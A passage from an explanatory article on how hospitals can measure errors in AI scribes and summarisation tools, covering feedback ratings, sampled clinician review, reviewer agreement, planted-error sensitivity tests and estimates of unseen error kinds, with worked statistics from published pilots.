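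The percentages probably rest on small numbers. They fit 11 error reports out of 14 comments in September and 6 out of 20 in December, or multiples of these. Even with counts that small, chance would produce such a large shift only about once in 75 times if the comments were independent. But with these counts, part of the fall in the share of error reports would come from extra praise. If positive comments had stayed at 2 instead of rising to 9, error reports would have made up 46% of the December comments rather than 30%.

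The mix of feedback can also change while the notes get no better. Clinicians may not bother to report the same fault twice. Those the tool served worst may have stopped using it, leaving satisfied users to give feedback, and Shah, Hines and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent engaged power users. Clinicians may have learned to speak in the way the software handles best. They may also have come to trust the notes and read them less closely, in which case more errors would reach the chart while the feedback improved. Shah and colleagues at Stanford worry about this last possibility and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents.

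Shah, Hines and colleagues argue that clinicians kept sending comments, so they had not lost interest. That is fair, but a steady number of comments means something quite different if the number of notes has doubled. Some further data would help to separate the explanations:

- **Error reports per 1,000 notes from clinicians who stayed throughout.** If their rate held steady while the overall rate fell, the change came from who was using the tool.
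- **A blind review of random notes from September and December.** Reviewers who don't know the month can estimate whether errors per note fell, whoever was complaining.
- **The September recordings, run again through the December version.** Better notes from the same recordings would mean that the software had improved, since the speech is identical.
- **Edits and openings of the transcript.** If both fell while the blind review found as many errors as before, clinicians were probably checking less.

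### Silence after the pilot

At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, the share of a chat assistant's answers that users rated fell after its pilot. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 28 senior physicians tried the assistant for a month and rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Over five months, 1,028 people used it and left 190 ratings, on less than 1% of the answers. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and rated more because they knew they were being observed. They also point out that rating takes time on a busy ward, and that users have no reason to rate an answer that is merely good enough.

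The pilot's feedback, published in full, shows that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. One physician gave a thumbs-up and then wrote that the assistant had misreported an eye operation. Another chose "accurate information" as the reason for a thumbs-up but explained that the advice about osteoporosis didn't suit the patient's drug. A third reported a hallucination because the assistant mentioned palliative care, which wasn't in the notes, but added that the team was considering it. Nobody gave feedback on note writing, which made up 15% of the pilot's use.

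With so little feedback, a low number of reported errors doesn't show that errors are rare. Griot and colleagues wrote in their manuscript that hallucinations and factual mistakes "were rare". In the published version, they correctly wrote only that users infrequently reported them, and that the low feedback rate limits any conclusion about how common they were.

### Half a report per hundred errors

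Suppose that a tool makes 100 clinically relevant errors. In a simulated inbox, doctors caught about a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies, and still rated the drafts favourably, so assume that users notice one error in three. If they report 1.6% of those, the overall rating rate at Stanford, the hospital receives

100 × 1/3 × 0.016 = 0.53 reports.

At that rate, a fault would have to cause about 560 errors before the hospital had a 95% chance of receiving even one report.

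The 1.6% is the weakest assumption, because people who notice an error are probably more likely to respond than those who don't. The table shows how many reports the hospital would receive per 100 errors under other assumptions. The middle column uses the rating rate from the Brussels pilot, and the 25% is a generous guess.

| Errors that users notice | 1.6% reported | 5.8% reported | 25% reported |
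|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 16.7 |

If Stanford's users rated 1.6% of interactions and a third of those ratings were negative, about 0.5% of interactions got a thumbs-down. Half of the sampled summaries had two or more unsupported claims. Assuming people rate summaries about as often as other answers, only about one in 100 of those summaries would have got a thumbs-down, even if no other summaries did.

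A hospital could gain many more reports by getting clinicians to report the errors they already notice than by helping them notice more. If clinicians noticed every error instead of one in three, the number of reports would only triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 per 100 errors. If they reported half of the errors they already notice, it would rise to about 17. Griot and colleagues suggest a simpler rating form, and Unell and colleagues suggest seeking feedback from the groups that seldom give it. A hospital could also ask for a rating on a random one in fifty answers, so that it knows how many people declined. But errors that nobody notices would still go unreported, and those are likely to be the subtle ones, such as two events in the wrong order.

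### What ratings do well

Users are good at noticing problems that interfere with their work. Of the 107 comments on Hyperscribe, 22 concerned workflow and the recording controls. One clinician found that a recording could not be stopped while it was paused. The team's tests on stored cases could not have revealed this, and the team redesigned the controls. In Brussels, a physician asked why the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology, and the hospital's software turned out not to index pathology results correctly. A fault like that can affect every patient who has had a biopsy, so a single good comment is very useful.

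Ratings can also help compare two models in the same tool. Unell and colleagues found that users rejected 46.6% of the rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 25.5% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it agrees with the hallucination estimates that led Stanford's team to recommend retiring GPT-4o mini. The comparison would be stronger if ChatEHR assigned models at random. It chooses them partly by the length of the record, so the two models may have handled different kinds of patients.

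Ratings also show which users a tool serves badly. Patient flow coordinators, who arrange beds and transfers, rejected 33 of the 48 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 24 of 142. Physicians reviewing the answers the coordinators rejected might find no medical errors, so asking the coordinators is probably the quickest way to learn what those answers lacked.

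## Reviewing a sample of outputs

A hospital can ask clinicians to check a sample of outputs, including answers that nobody rated. The review still depends on the clinicians noticing the errors.

### What to count and what reviewers need to see

Before drawing a sample, the team has to decide what counts as one item. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that MedAgentBrief, Stanford's tool for summarising hospital stays, wrote a new draft for each patient every night, so 384 discharges produced 1,274 drafts. An error in Tuesday's draft may well reappear in Wednesday's. If Thursday's draft is correct and is the last before discharge, the team will count two errors if it counts every draft and none if it counts only final drafts.

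Counting errors per decision or per admission can give very different error rates. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed patients' records to AI systems in stages and asked for a decision at each one. For patients from one Chinese cardiology department, clinicians judged that 23% to 29% of the decisions, depending on the stage, could cause moderate or severe harm. But among the replayed admissions in which the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one such decision. For chart summaries, the share with at least one serious error is probably the most useful figure, because a doctor reads the whole summary. Errors per statement are better for comparing tools that write at different lengths.

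A reviewer who sees only the output can judge whether it makes sense, but not whether it is true. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated record. The summary said that a doctor had increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was getting worse, a common reason that few readers would question. The full record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control.

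To check an AI scribe's note, a reviewer needs more than the chart, because the source is a conversation. Without a recording or transcript, the reviewer is unlikely to find omissions, since, as *For the record* points out, this requires recognising what is absent. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven commercial scribes the same eight consultations, performed by actors, and compared the notes with transcripts that a person had checked. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors.

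Some information is better hidden from reviewers. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, compared summaries by doctors and by a language model without knowing which were which. Chen and colleagues also hid what happened after each decision. A reviewer who knew that Mrs Ellis had bled again would probably judge her March summary more harshly than one who didn't.

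Human-written notes also help to interpret an omission. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six with omissions. Six physicians had each written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The team concluded that the missing items were probably not critical to safety. That seems reasonable, though busy physicians can also leave out things that matter.

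### Uniform, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a uniform sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the overall rate. But a small group of patients will contribute few outputs, even if the tool performs badly for them.

A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups and draws a set number from each, which can be proportional to the group's size. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) sampled 1,570 messages in proportion to each medical specialty's share. Physicians then reviewed 100 of these, half from messages that an automated checker had flagged and half from the rest. This equal split gives reviewers more errors to examine, but the sample's raw error rate no longer estimates the tool's overall error rate.

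Suppose that a tool wrote 10,000 summaries last quarter, 1,000 of them from very long records. The team reviews 200 from each group.

| Record | Summaries | Reviewed | Found wrong | Each reviewed summary stands for | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| All others | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 45 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 34 | | 330 |

The reviewers found errors in 34 of 400 summaries, or 8.5%, but very long records made up half of that sample and only a tenth of the total. To correct for this, the team multiplies the number of wrong summaries found in each group by the group's size divided by the number reviewed. This gives 30 × 5 = 150 for the very long records and 4 × 45 = 180 for the rest, or an estimated 330 wrong summaries out of 10,000 (3.3%).

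A uniform sample of 400 would have estimated the overall rate about as precisely, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5% to 5% either way. But it would have included only about 40 very long records. If six of their summaries were wrong, the true error rate for such records could be between 7% and 29%, compared with 11% to 21% when the team reviews 200. The extra reviews therefore make the estimate for long records much more precise but barely improve the overall estimate. If reviewers missed a single error among the ordinary summaries, the estimated total of incorrect summaries would be 45 too low.

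Risk-weighted sampling gives outputs a higher chance of selection when they score as more likely to be wrong. It works well for finding and fixing errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested the idea on a model that identified which line of treatment each patient was on. When clinicians reviewed patients in the order chosen by a risk-ranking method, they had to review 44.6% of cases to reduce the error remaining in the whole group to 5%, compared with 81.9% in random order.

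It is easy to read too much into the errors at the top of such a ranking. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), which concerns translation from Pali rather than medicine, found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest passages. After weighting, the rate for the whole collection was 2.9%, or about 1,363 passages. The riskiest 500 contained only 140 of those, so someone who reviewed nothing else would have found errors quickly and missed nine-tenths of them. (A panel of language models labelled these errors, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

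Reweighting works only if every output had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the team never reviews summaries scored as low-risk, no weighting can account for the errors in them. Part of every sample should therefore be random, as with detailed logs, especially if the team hopes to find failure modes that nobody has listed.

### Scoring severity and settling disagreements

A missing penicillin allergy should count for more than a wrong author on a note. Draper and colleagues had four doctors score each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal) and averaged the scores. Only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the severe errors, which a team tracking only hallucinations would have missed.

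Averaging scores can hide disagreement. If two doctors score an error 1 and two score it 5, the average is 3, which none of them chose. Chen and colleagues used three reviewers and took the middle score, but sent a decision to a senior physician if the harm scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 3, or if a reviewer disputed a critical treatment, a discharge or an emergency action. The senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions to check the referral rule, since three reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

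The simplest measure of agreement, the percentage of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict, is misleading when errors are uncommon. Suppose that two reviewers each flag 10% of notes at random. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both let the note pass. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that could remain:

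kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two reviewers agreed on 90% of notes when chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Clinicians seem to find it particularly hard to agree on potential harm. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten people with clinical backgrounds judged whether each of 50 faulty decisions could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.16. The method may partly explain this low figure, because every item was already a suspected error and kappa tends to be low when items are similar. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, pairs of experts agreed closely on the quality of notes in general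 medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and orthopaedics, but less closely in cardiology. That study used a different measure of agreement, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, a hospital that reports a rate of harmful errors should also report how well its reviewers agreed, because another panel could easily arrive at a different rate from the same notes.

Having two reviewers check every item doubles the number of readings. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked 225 verdicts of an automated scoring program, but only 25 went to both, so the review took 250 readings instead of 450. However, 25 items give only a rough estimate of agreement. If two reviewers agreed on 20 of 25, their true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%.

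### 356 notes at UC Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians in the pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of the drafts. They filled in a short form about four kinds of error and scored the severity of each from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

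They found omissions in 64 drafts (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). Another 33 (9.3%) contained what the form called accidental inclusions, such as something said in the visit but attributed to the wrong person. Four showed bias. About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems, but 19 (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5 for severity. In one, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. In another, it wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

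If the 356 drafts were a random sample, the true rate of serious errors would plausibly lie between 3.4% and 8.2%. Across all 7,545 notes, that would mean roughly 260 to 620 drafts with a serious error, with a central estimate of about 400.

But the drafts were not a random sample, because the physicians had volunteered to try the scribe and chose which notes from their own clinics to review. The team asked each physician for 20 reviews and sent regular reminders, yet the median was 11. Physicians may have skipped reviews on their busiest days, when they would also have had the least time to speak clearly for the recording.

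The physicians also used the scribe for anywhere from 10 to 809 notes. If one physician reviewed 11 of 800 notes and another reviewed 11 of 40, each review would represent about 73 notes for the first physician but fewer than four for the second. The 5.3% rate counts every reviewed draft equally, so it gives occasional users too much influence. Weighting each physician's results by the number of notes they produced would correct this, and could raise or lower the rate.

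These physicians reviewed their own visits, a median of 3.9 hours afterward, so they could notice that a topic was missing even without a transcript. But they were relying on memory. The form also asked whether the draft left out anything they would have included themselves, so a patient's remark about weight loss would not count as an omission if both the physician and the scribe overlooked it. Only one person reviewed each draft, so nobody can calculate how well reviewers agreed.

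Their severity scores were personal judgements too. One draft confused a drug the patient had stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before, and the physician scored this error 3, just below the threshold for serious harm. The mistake about when Mrs Ellis took apixaban could easily have received the same score, and the 5.3% would then not have included it.

All these figures describe uncorrected drafts. How many of the errors reached the final record depends on how carefully the physicians edited. In the 960 notes with editing data, they changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some of those notes presumably needed no changes. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of untouched notes over time, because a rise could mean that physicians were checking less.

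### Stanford's discharge-summary pilot

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief on a 24-bed unit for ten weeks from August 2025. Eleven physicians received its drafts by email each morning and could use or ignore them. They gave feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm if used unedited and one was likely to cause moderate harm, which leaves 11 with some potential for mild harm.

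As at UC Davis, the users chose which drafts to review. They gave feedback for 88 of the 219 discharges where they used the AI's text, but for only 12 of the 165 where they did not. If physicians tended to reject the worst drafts, the sample leaves out many of those drafts. The pilot's organizers could have corrected for this by asking for feedback on a random share of each group and weighting the results, as in the example of the very long records.

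The draft that one physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, it did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course, or that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have mistaken the oral antibiotics for a continuation of the treatment. Two independent investigators then reviewed the case and decided that the summary posed no risk. They may well have been right, but if only alarming ratings get a second opinion, the second opinions can only lower the estimate of harm. Sending a random ten of the 88 "no harm" drafts to the same investigators would have made the check fairer.

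Another reason to want an outside view is that the physicians misjudged how much time the tool saved them. They believed it saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most three. Potential harm is harder to judge than time.

Omission and inaccuracy rates also depend on how each project defines them. TechTarget quotes the study's finding that the omissions fell into three groups, one of which was a failure to convey uncertainty or competing diagnoses. Shah and colleagues count lost uncertainty as an inaccuracy, so the same sentence could count as an omission in one Stanford project and an inaccuracy in another.

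### How many reviews are enough

No physician in the Stanford pilot reported potential for severe harm, but the pilot had only 100 drafts and could have missed a rare failure. If a failure affects a share *p* of outputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows how to use this formula to set an upper limit on *p*, which is the value at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures.

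(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 reviews that find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 300, as high as 1%. Drug-safety researchers use this *rule of three* to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that if none of 1,250 patients given a painkiller had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

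*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The limits for subgroups are much looser. If 50 of 300 clean summaries were for patients on blood thinners, the error rate for such patients could still be 6%.

A team can also work out how many outputs to review from how often the failure it is worried about occurs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects one output in 1,000, it needs to review about 3,000 outputs. If each review takes ten minutes, that is 500 hours of clinicians' time.

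Many published reviews are far smaller. The San Francisco comparison covered 100 hospital stays, and *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits. Samples of that size can measure common errors, but they have less than a 10% chance of including an error that occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases.

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every error they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds zero events to ask how thorough the search was. If reviewers detect only a third of errors, roughly the share doctors caught in the simulated inbox, they will catch a 1-in-1,000 failure on average once in 3,000 reviews. The team then needs about 9,000 reviews, or 1,500 hours.

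| Outputs reviewed | Upper limit if no errors found, all errors detectable | Same, if reviewers detect a third | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 failure, all detectable | Same, if reviewers detect a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% | 26% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 63% | 28% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 95% | 63% |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

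A hospital may prefer to review a fixed percentage of outputs. Suppose it reviews 10%, and a tool reversed the order of events in ten summaries last quarter. Each of the ten had a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten were left out is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If reviewers detect a third of the errors they read, the chance of finding none rises to 71%. Finding one may not help much, because a single reversed date looks like an isolated slip. Even if reviewers detected every error they read, the hospital would have only a 26% chance of finding two or more.

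### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

*Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of real errors in the reviewed material that a reviewer detects. It is hard to measure because nobody knows how many real errors there are. One way to estimate it is to take summaries that two careful reviewers have already checked against the chart and plant errors in a few of them, such as a changed date, a wrong dose or a deleted allergy. The altered copies go into the review queue alongside ordinary outputs, and never into a patient's record. If reviewers catch 10 of 30 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 33%.

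Researchers have tested software in the same way. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* mentions an evaluation of GPT-4 on cancer pathology reports containing deliberately introduced errors.

If reviewers raise no false alarms, correcting an error rate is simple:

true rate = observed rate / sensitivity

If reviewers find errors in 4% of summaries but detect only half of all errors, the true rate is 8%. Taylor and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, but the true rate of serious errors would be 8% rather than 5.3% if the UC Davis physicians caught two-thirds of them, and 16% if they caught only a third.

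False alarms push the other way, so the team should also see how often reviewers flag the checked summaries that nobody altered. The formula then becomes:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If the observed error rate is 4%, sensitivity is 50% and reviewers wrongly flag 2% of correct summaries, the true rate is 0.02/0.48, or 4.2%. Without false alarms the estimate would be 8%, so even a 2% false-alarm rate cuts it almost in half.

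The corrected error rate is very uncertain when reviewers' sensitivity is measured on only a few planted errors. Catching 10 of 30 is compatible with a sensitivity from 19% to 51%. If reviewers found errors in 4% of summaries and raised no false alarms, the true rate could then be anything from 8% to 21%, and sampling error in the 4% widens that range further.

Reviewers may also be better or worse at detecting planted errors than natural ones. A person who plants an error usually changes one detail and leaves the rest of the text alone, so the summary may contradict itself. When a language model makes an error, it tends to write surrounding sentences that fit the error. The false reason for the diabetes drug was convincing because it was the sort of reason a doctor would have. Convincing errors take much more work to plant, and a test made up of wrong doses would probably overstate how well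 reviewers detect convincing errors. Planted errors also come only from failure modes that somebody has thought of.

The test can change the reviewers' behaviour too. If a tenth of the outputs in the queue contain planted errors, reviewers will find something wrong quite often and may look harder than they would if nearly every output were right. Planting fewer errors and spreading them over several months would reduce this effect, but the team would wait longer for a usable estimate.

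Errors that occur naturally in a model's output can help check whether reviewers catch mistakes. In the emergency department study, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft. Five removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. A single error can't establish how often reviewers miss mistakes, but it is a good reason to test the people who will do the reviewing, including the junior ones.

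Two reviewers who read the same outputs independently can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests that the first reviewer finds about 60% of errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, there were about 20. The two reviewers found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four. This calculation assumes that each error was equally easy to find and that one reviewer's misses were unrelated to the other's. In practice, both are likely to miss the same subtle errors, so the number missed is probably higher than four.

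## Finding kinds of failure that nobody listed in advance

Critics argue that sampled review has the same weakness as planted errors, because its designers build it around failures they already know.

### Where the list gets in

What a team already knows first affects how many outputs it reviews, because it has to decide how rare a failure it wants to catch. If every failure it knows of affects at least one output in 100, it will probably consider 300 reviews enough, but a sample of that size would probably miss a failure that affects one output in 1,000.

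Prior knowledge also guides the choice of strata. Sampling extra summaries of very long records helps if length causes the errors, but the extra reviews go to the wrong patients if the model instead fails on those who transferred from another hospital and whose old records arrive as scanned letters.

The scoring form is a third way to find unlisted kinds of failure. On the UC Davis form, a physician reviewing Mrs Ellis's summary would have had no obvious place to record that it wrongly put her apixaban after her bleed. The physician might have ticked "hallucination", and the team would then have counted one more hallucination without learning that the tool reverses the order of events.

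Reviewers can only report what they recognise, and they usually see one output at a time. A tool might recommend a same-day appointment to 40% of men with chest pain and 34% of women with the same symptoms. Because many cases are borderline, a doctor could defend every one of these recommendations, and the problem would appear only in the totals.

Real models have shown failures that reviewing outputs one at a time would miss. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compared summaries of case notes and found that Google's Gemma gave less emphasis to women's physical and mental health than to men's. It tended to describe a man as disabled but a woman as requiring assistance, and either phrase would pass review on its own. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Outside medicine, *Evaluation Blindness* cites an AI agent whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88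 over five periods while the diversity of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its original level.

### What an open-ended random sample can do

Sampled review can find failures that nobody listed in advance. A hospital can draw outputs uniformly at random, without strata, and give a clinician each output with its source record. The clinician is asked what is wrong and answers on a blank page instead of a form with fixed categories. If 12 of 400 summaries reverse the order of two events, then 3% is an unbiased estimate of how often the tool does so, even if nobody on the team had thought of that error before.

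This reply deals with the strata and the form, so sampling can find failures that nobody listed in advance. But a uniform sample of ordinary size will still usually miss a rare failure. A larger budget helps with that, but not with errors that reviewers don't recognise. The estimate is unbiased only for errors they would recognise, and an error they never recognise will have an estimated rate of zero however many outputs they read.

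A list of past failures has the same gap. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) classifies the silent failures that two operators, one human and one AI, found in a single system of AI agents over eight weeks. It acknowledges that the collection leaves out failures that were still undetected when the study ended, and nobody knows how many there were.

### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some butterflies on an island and want to know how many species they missed. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) compare about twenty methods for estimating this in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Software engineers have borrowed the idea. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the things that tests discover as species and measures the remaining risk by the chance that the next test will reveal a new one.

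Suppose clinicians review a random sample of 500 outputs and find 60 errors, which they sort into 14 kinds. Five common kinds account for 48 of the errors, three kinds appear twice each, and six appear only once.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next error will be of a new kind:

kinds seen once / total errors = 6/60 = 10%

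If clinicians find 60 errors in 500 outputs, and six of those errors are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next error will be of a new kind is about 6 in 60. If the 60 errors were put in random order, the last would be of a kind absent from the other 59 only if it were one of those six, which has a chance of 6 in 60. The next error the clinicians find should be in nearly the same position. At the current error rate, they would at first meet a new kind about once in every 83 outputs, so another 250 reviews would probably reveal two or three new kinds.

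*Chao's lower bound*, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds the clinicians have not yet seen. Suppose that every kind of error appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, the number of kinds seen once divided by the number never seen should be about λ, and the number seen twice divided by the number seen once should be about λ/2. In this review the second ratio is 3/6, so λ is 1, and the number of kinds never seen should be about the same as the number seen once. In general,

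unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 6²/(2 × 3) = 6

In practice, some kinds of error are much rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missed. The formula therefore gives a minimum, so the tool probably makes at least about 20 kinds of error. This estimate is rough because the counts are so small. A version of the formula that corrects for small counts gives about four unseen kinds instead of six, and the usual 95% range for the estimate of six runs from one to about 34.

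At least six of 20 kinds of error (30%) are unseen, but they account for only about 10% of errors. The two results are consistent because each unseen kind is rare, though a rare kind can still be the most dangerous.

Both methods assume that the sample is random, that errors occur independently and that the kinds of error stay the same. One confused summary with five related mistakes breaks the second assumption, and a vendor's update can break the third. The methods also depend on how the clinicians sort the errors into kinds. The table shows what happens if they change their minds about a single pair.

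| How the clinicians sort the 60 errors | Kinds | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next error is of a new kind | Minimum unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 6 |
| Two errors seen once turn out to be the same kind | 13 | 4 | 4 | 7% | 2 |
| A kind seen twice turns out to be two kinds | 15 | 8 | 2 | 13% | 16 |

The Good–Turing estimate changes only moderately, while Chao's rises from 2 to 16. Biologists who count microbial species by their DNA have a similar problem. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) explain that a misread sequence can look like a new species seen once, and that such singles can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. They estimate the true number of singles from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. A hospital with 14 kinds of error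 has too few to use this method, but it can ask a second clinician to sort the errors again without seeing the first clinician's labels.

Even if every failure is sorted correctly, Chao's estimate of the number of kinds can be far too low. In Schmitz and Rahmann's simulations, this often happened when the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population and many species were rare. Reviewing 500 of 50,000 outputs would be a 1% sample.

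Neither estimate covers kinds of error that reviewers can't recognise. Such a kind can't appear among the 60, so it can't add to the number of singles. If a pharmacist joined the reviewers and recognised a few errors that the doctors had missed, the estimated number of unseen kinds might well go up, even though the tool had not changed.

Errors that are hard to recognise also cause trouble for manufacturers of medical devices, who watch people use their products and list the problems. Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*, explain that assuming every problem is equally easy to detect makes the list look more complete than it is. Suppose a device has 20 problems, and each user has a 50% chance of revealing each of ten of them but only a 2% chance of revealing each of the others. A calculation based on the average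 chance, 26%, predicts that eight users will reveal 91% of the problems, when they will actually reveal about 57%.

### Open coding and the NHS medication reviews

A team has to define the kinds of error before it can count them. In *open coding*, reviewers describe each error in their own words before any categories exist. Someone then groups similar descriptions, names the groups, rereads the earlier errors with these names in mind, and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

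Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) developed their categories in this gradual way in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the coded records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, and asked it to find problems with each patient's medicines and recommend what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its answers for 277 patients, whom the team chose to cover a wide range of complexity and risk.

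The model was 95.7% accurate at judging whether a patient had any problem that needed action. It flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found one, and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. But its full answer, including the problems and the remedy, was correct for only 130 of the 277 patients. Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the failure | Failures | Example |
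|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence when information was lacking | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without suggesting specialist advice or considering that a serious illness might return |
| A standard guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Advised a frail woman of 80 to restart four heart medicines that had been stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in the UK | 30 | Treated 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril as a duplicate, though no single tablet provides the intended 3.75 mg |
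| Wrong facts | 25 | Said that a brand of nitrate contained clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots |
| The right goal, but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

Normand and colleagues class 25 of these failures as factual errors and the other 153 as *contextual*, meaning that the model did not apply its knowledge properly to the patient or the setting. A program that checks facts would therefore miss most of the failures. For example, the advice to restart four heart medicines was based on accurate facts about the woman's diagnoses and past prescriptions. A clinician had to recognise that for someone so frail, comfort may matter more than following the guideline.

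Normand and colleagues judged that 92% of the failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One failure could have caused severe harm because the model recommended stopping verapamil at once, without accounting for the fact that the patient took it to control their heart rate.

The six-to-one ratio probably depends a good deal on the set-up. The model received no free-text notes, which is where doctors usually record what a frail patient wants from treatment. Its instructions also called for decisive action, which may have made it overconfident. Missing information can't explain every failure, though, because the instructions stated that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose, and the model still mistook such combinations for errors. An AI scribe mainly has to report what people said, so a larger share of its errors would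 probably be factual.

The categories also overlap. In 12 of the 23 cases with an unsafe route, the model should have gathered more information first, which is much like the main problem in the overconfident group. Another team might have grouped these cases together, just as the clinicians in the example of the 60 errors might have merged two kinds of error.

A more serious limitation is that only one clinician judged the patients, and that clinician could see the model's answers. The clinician agreed with all 59 of the model's verdicts that nothing needed to be done. Yet when Normand and colleagues reran the model on patients it had left unflagged, it flagged them 37% of the time. Some of those new flags were presumably false alarms, but a clinician working independently might have found problems in some of the 59. They estimate that seeing the answers raised agreement by at least 7.9 percentage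 points. Any kind of failure that both the model and the clinician overlooked is missing from the 178.

### Comparing groups of patients

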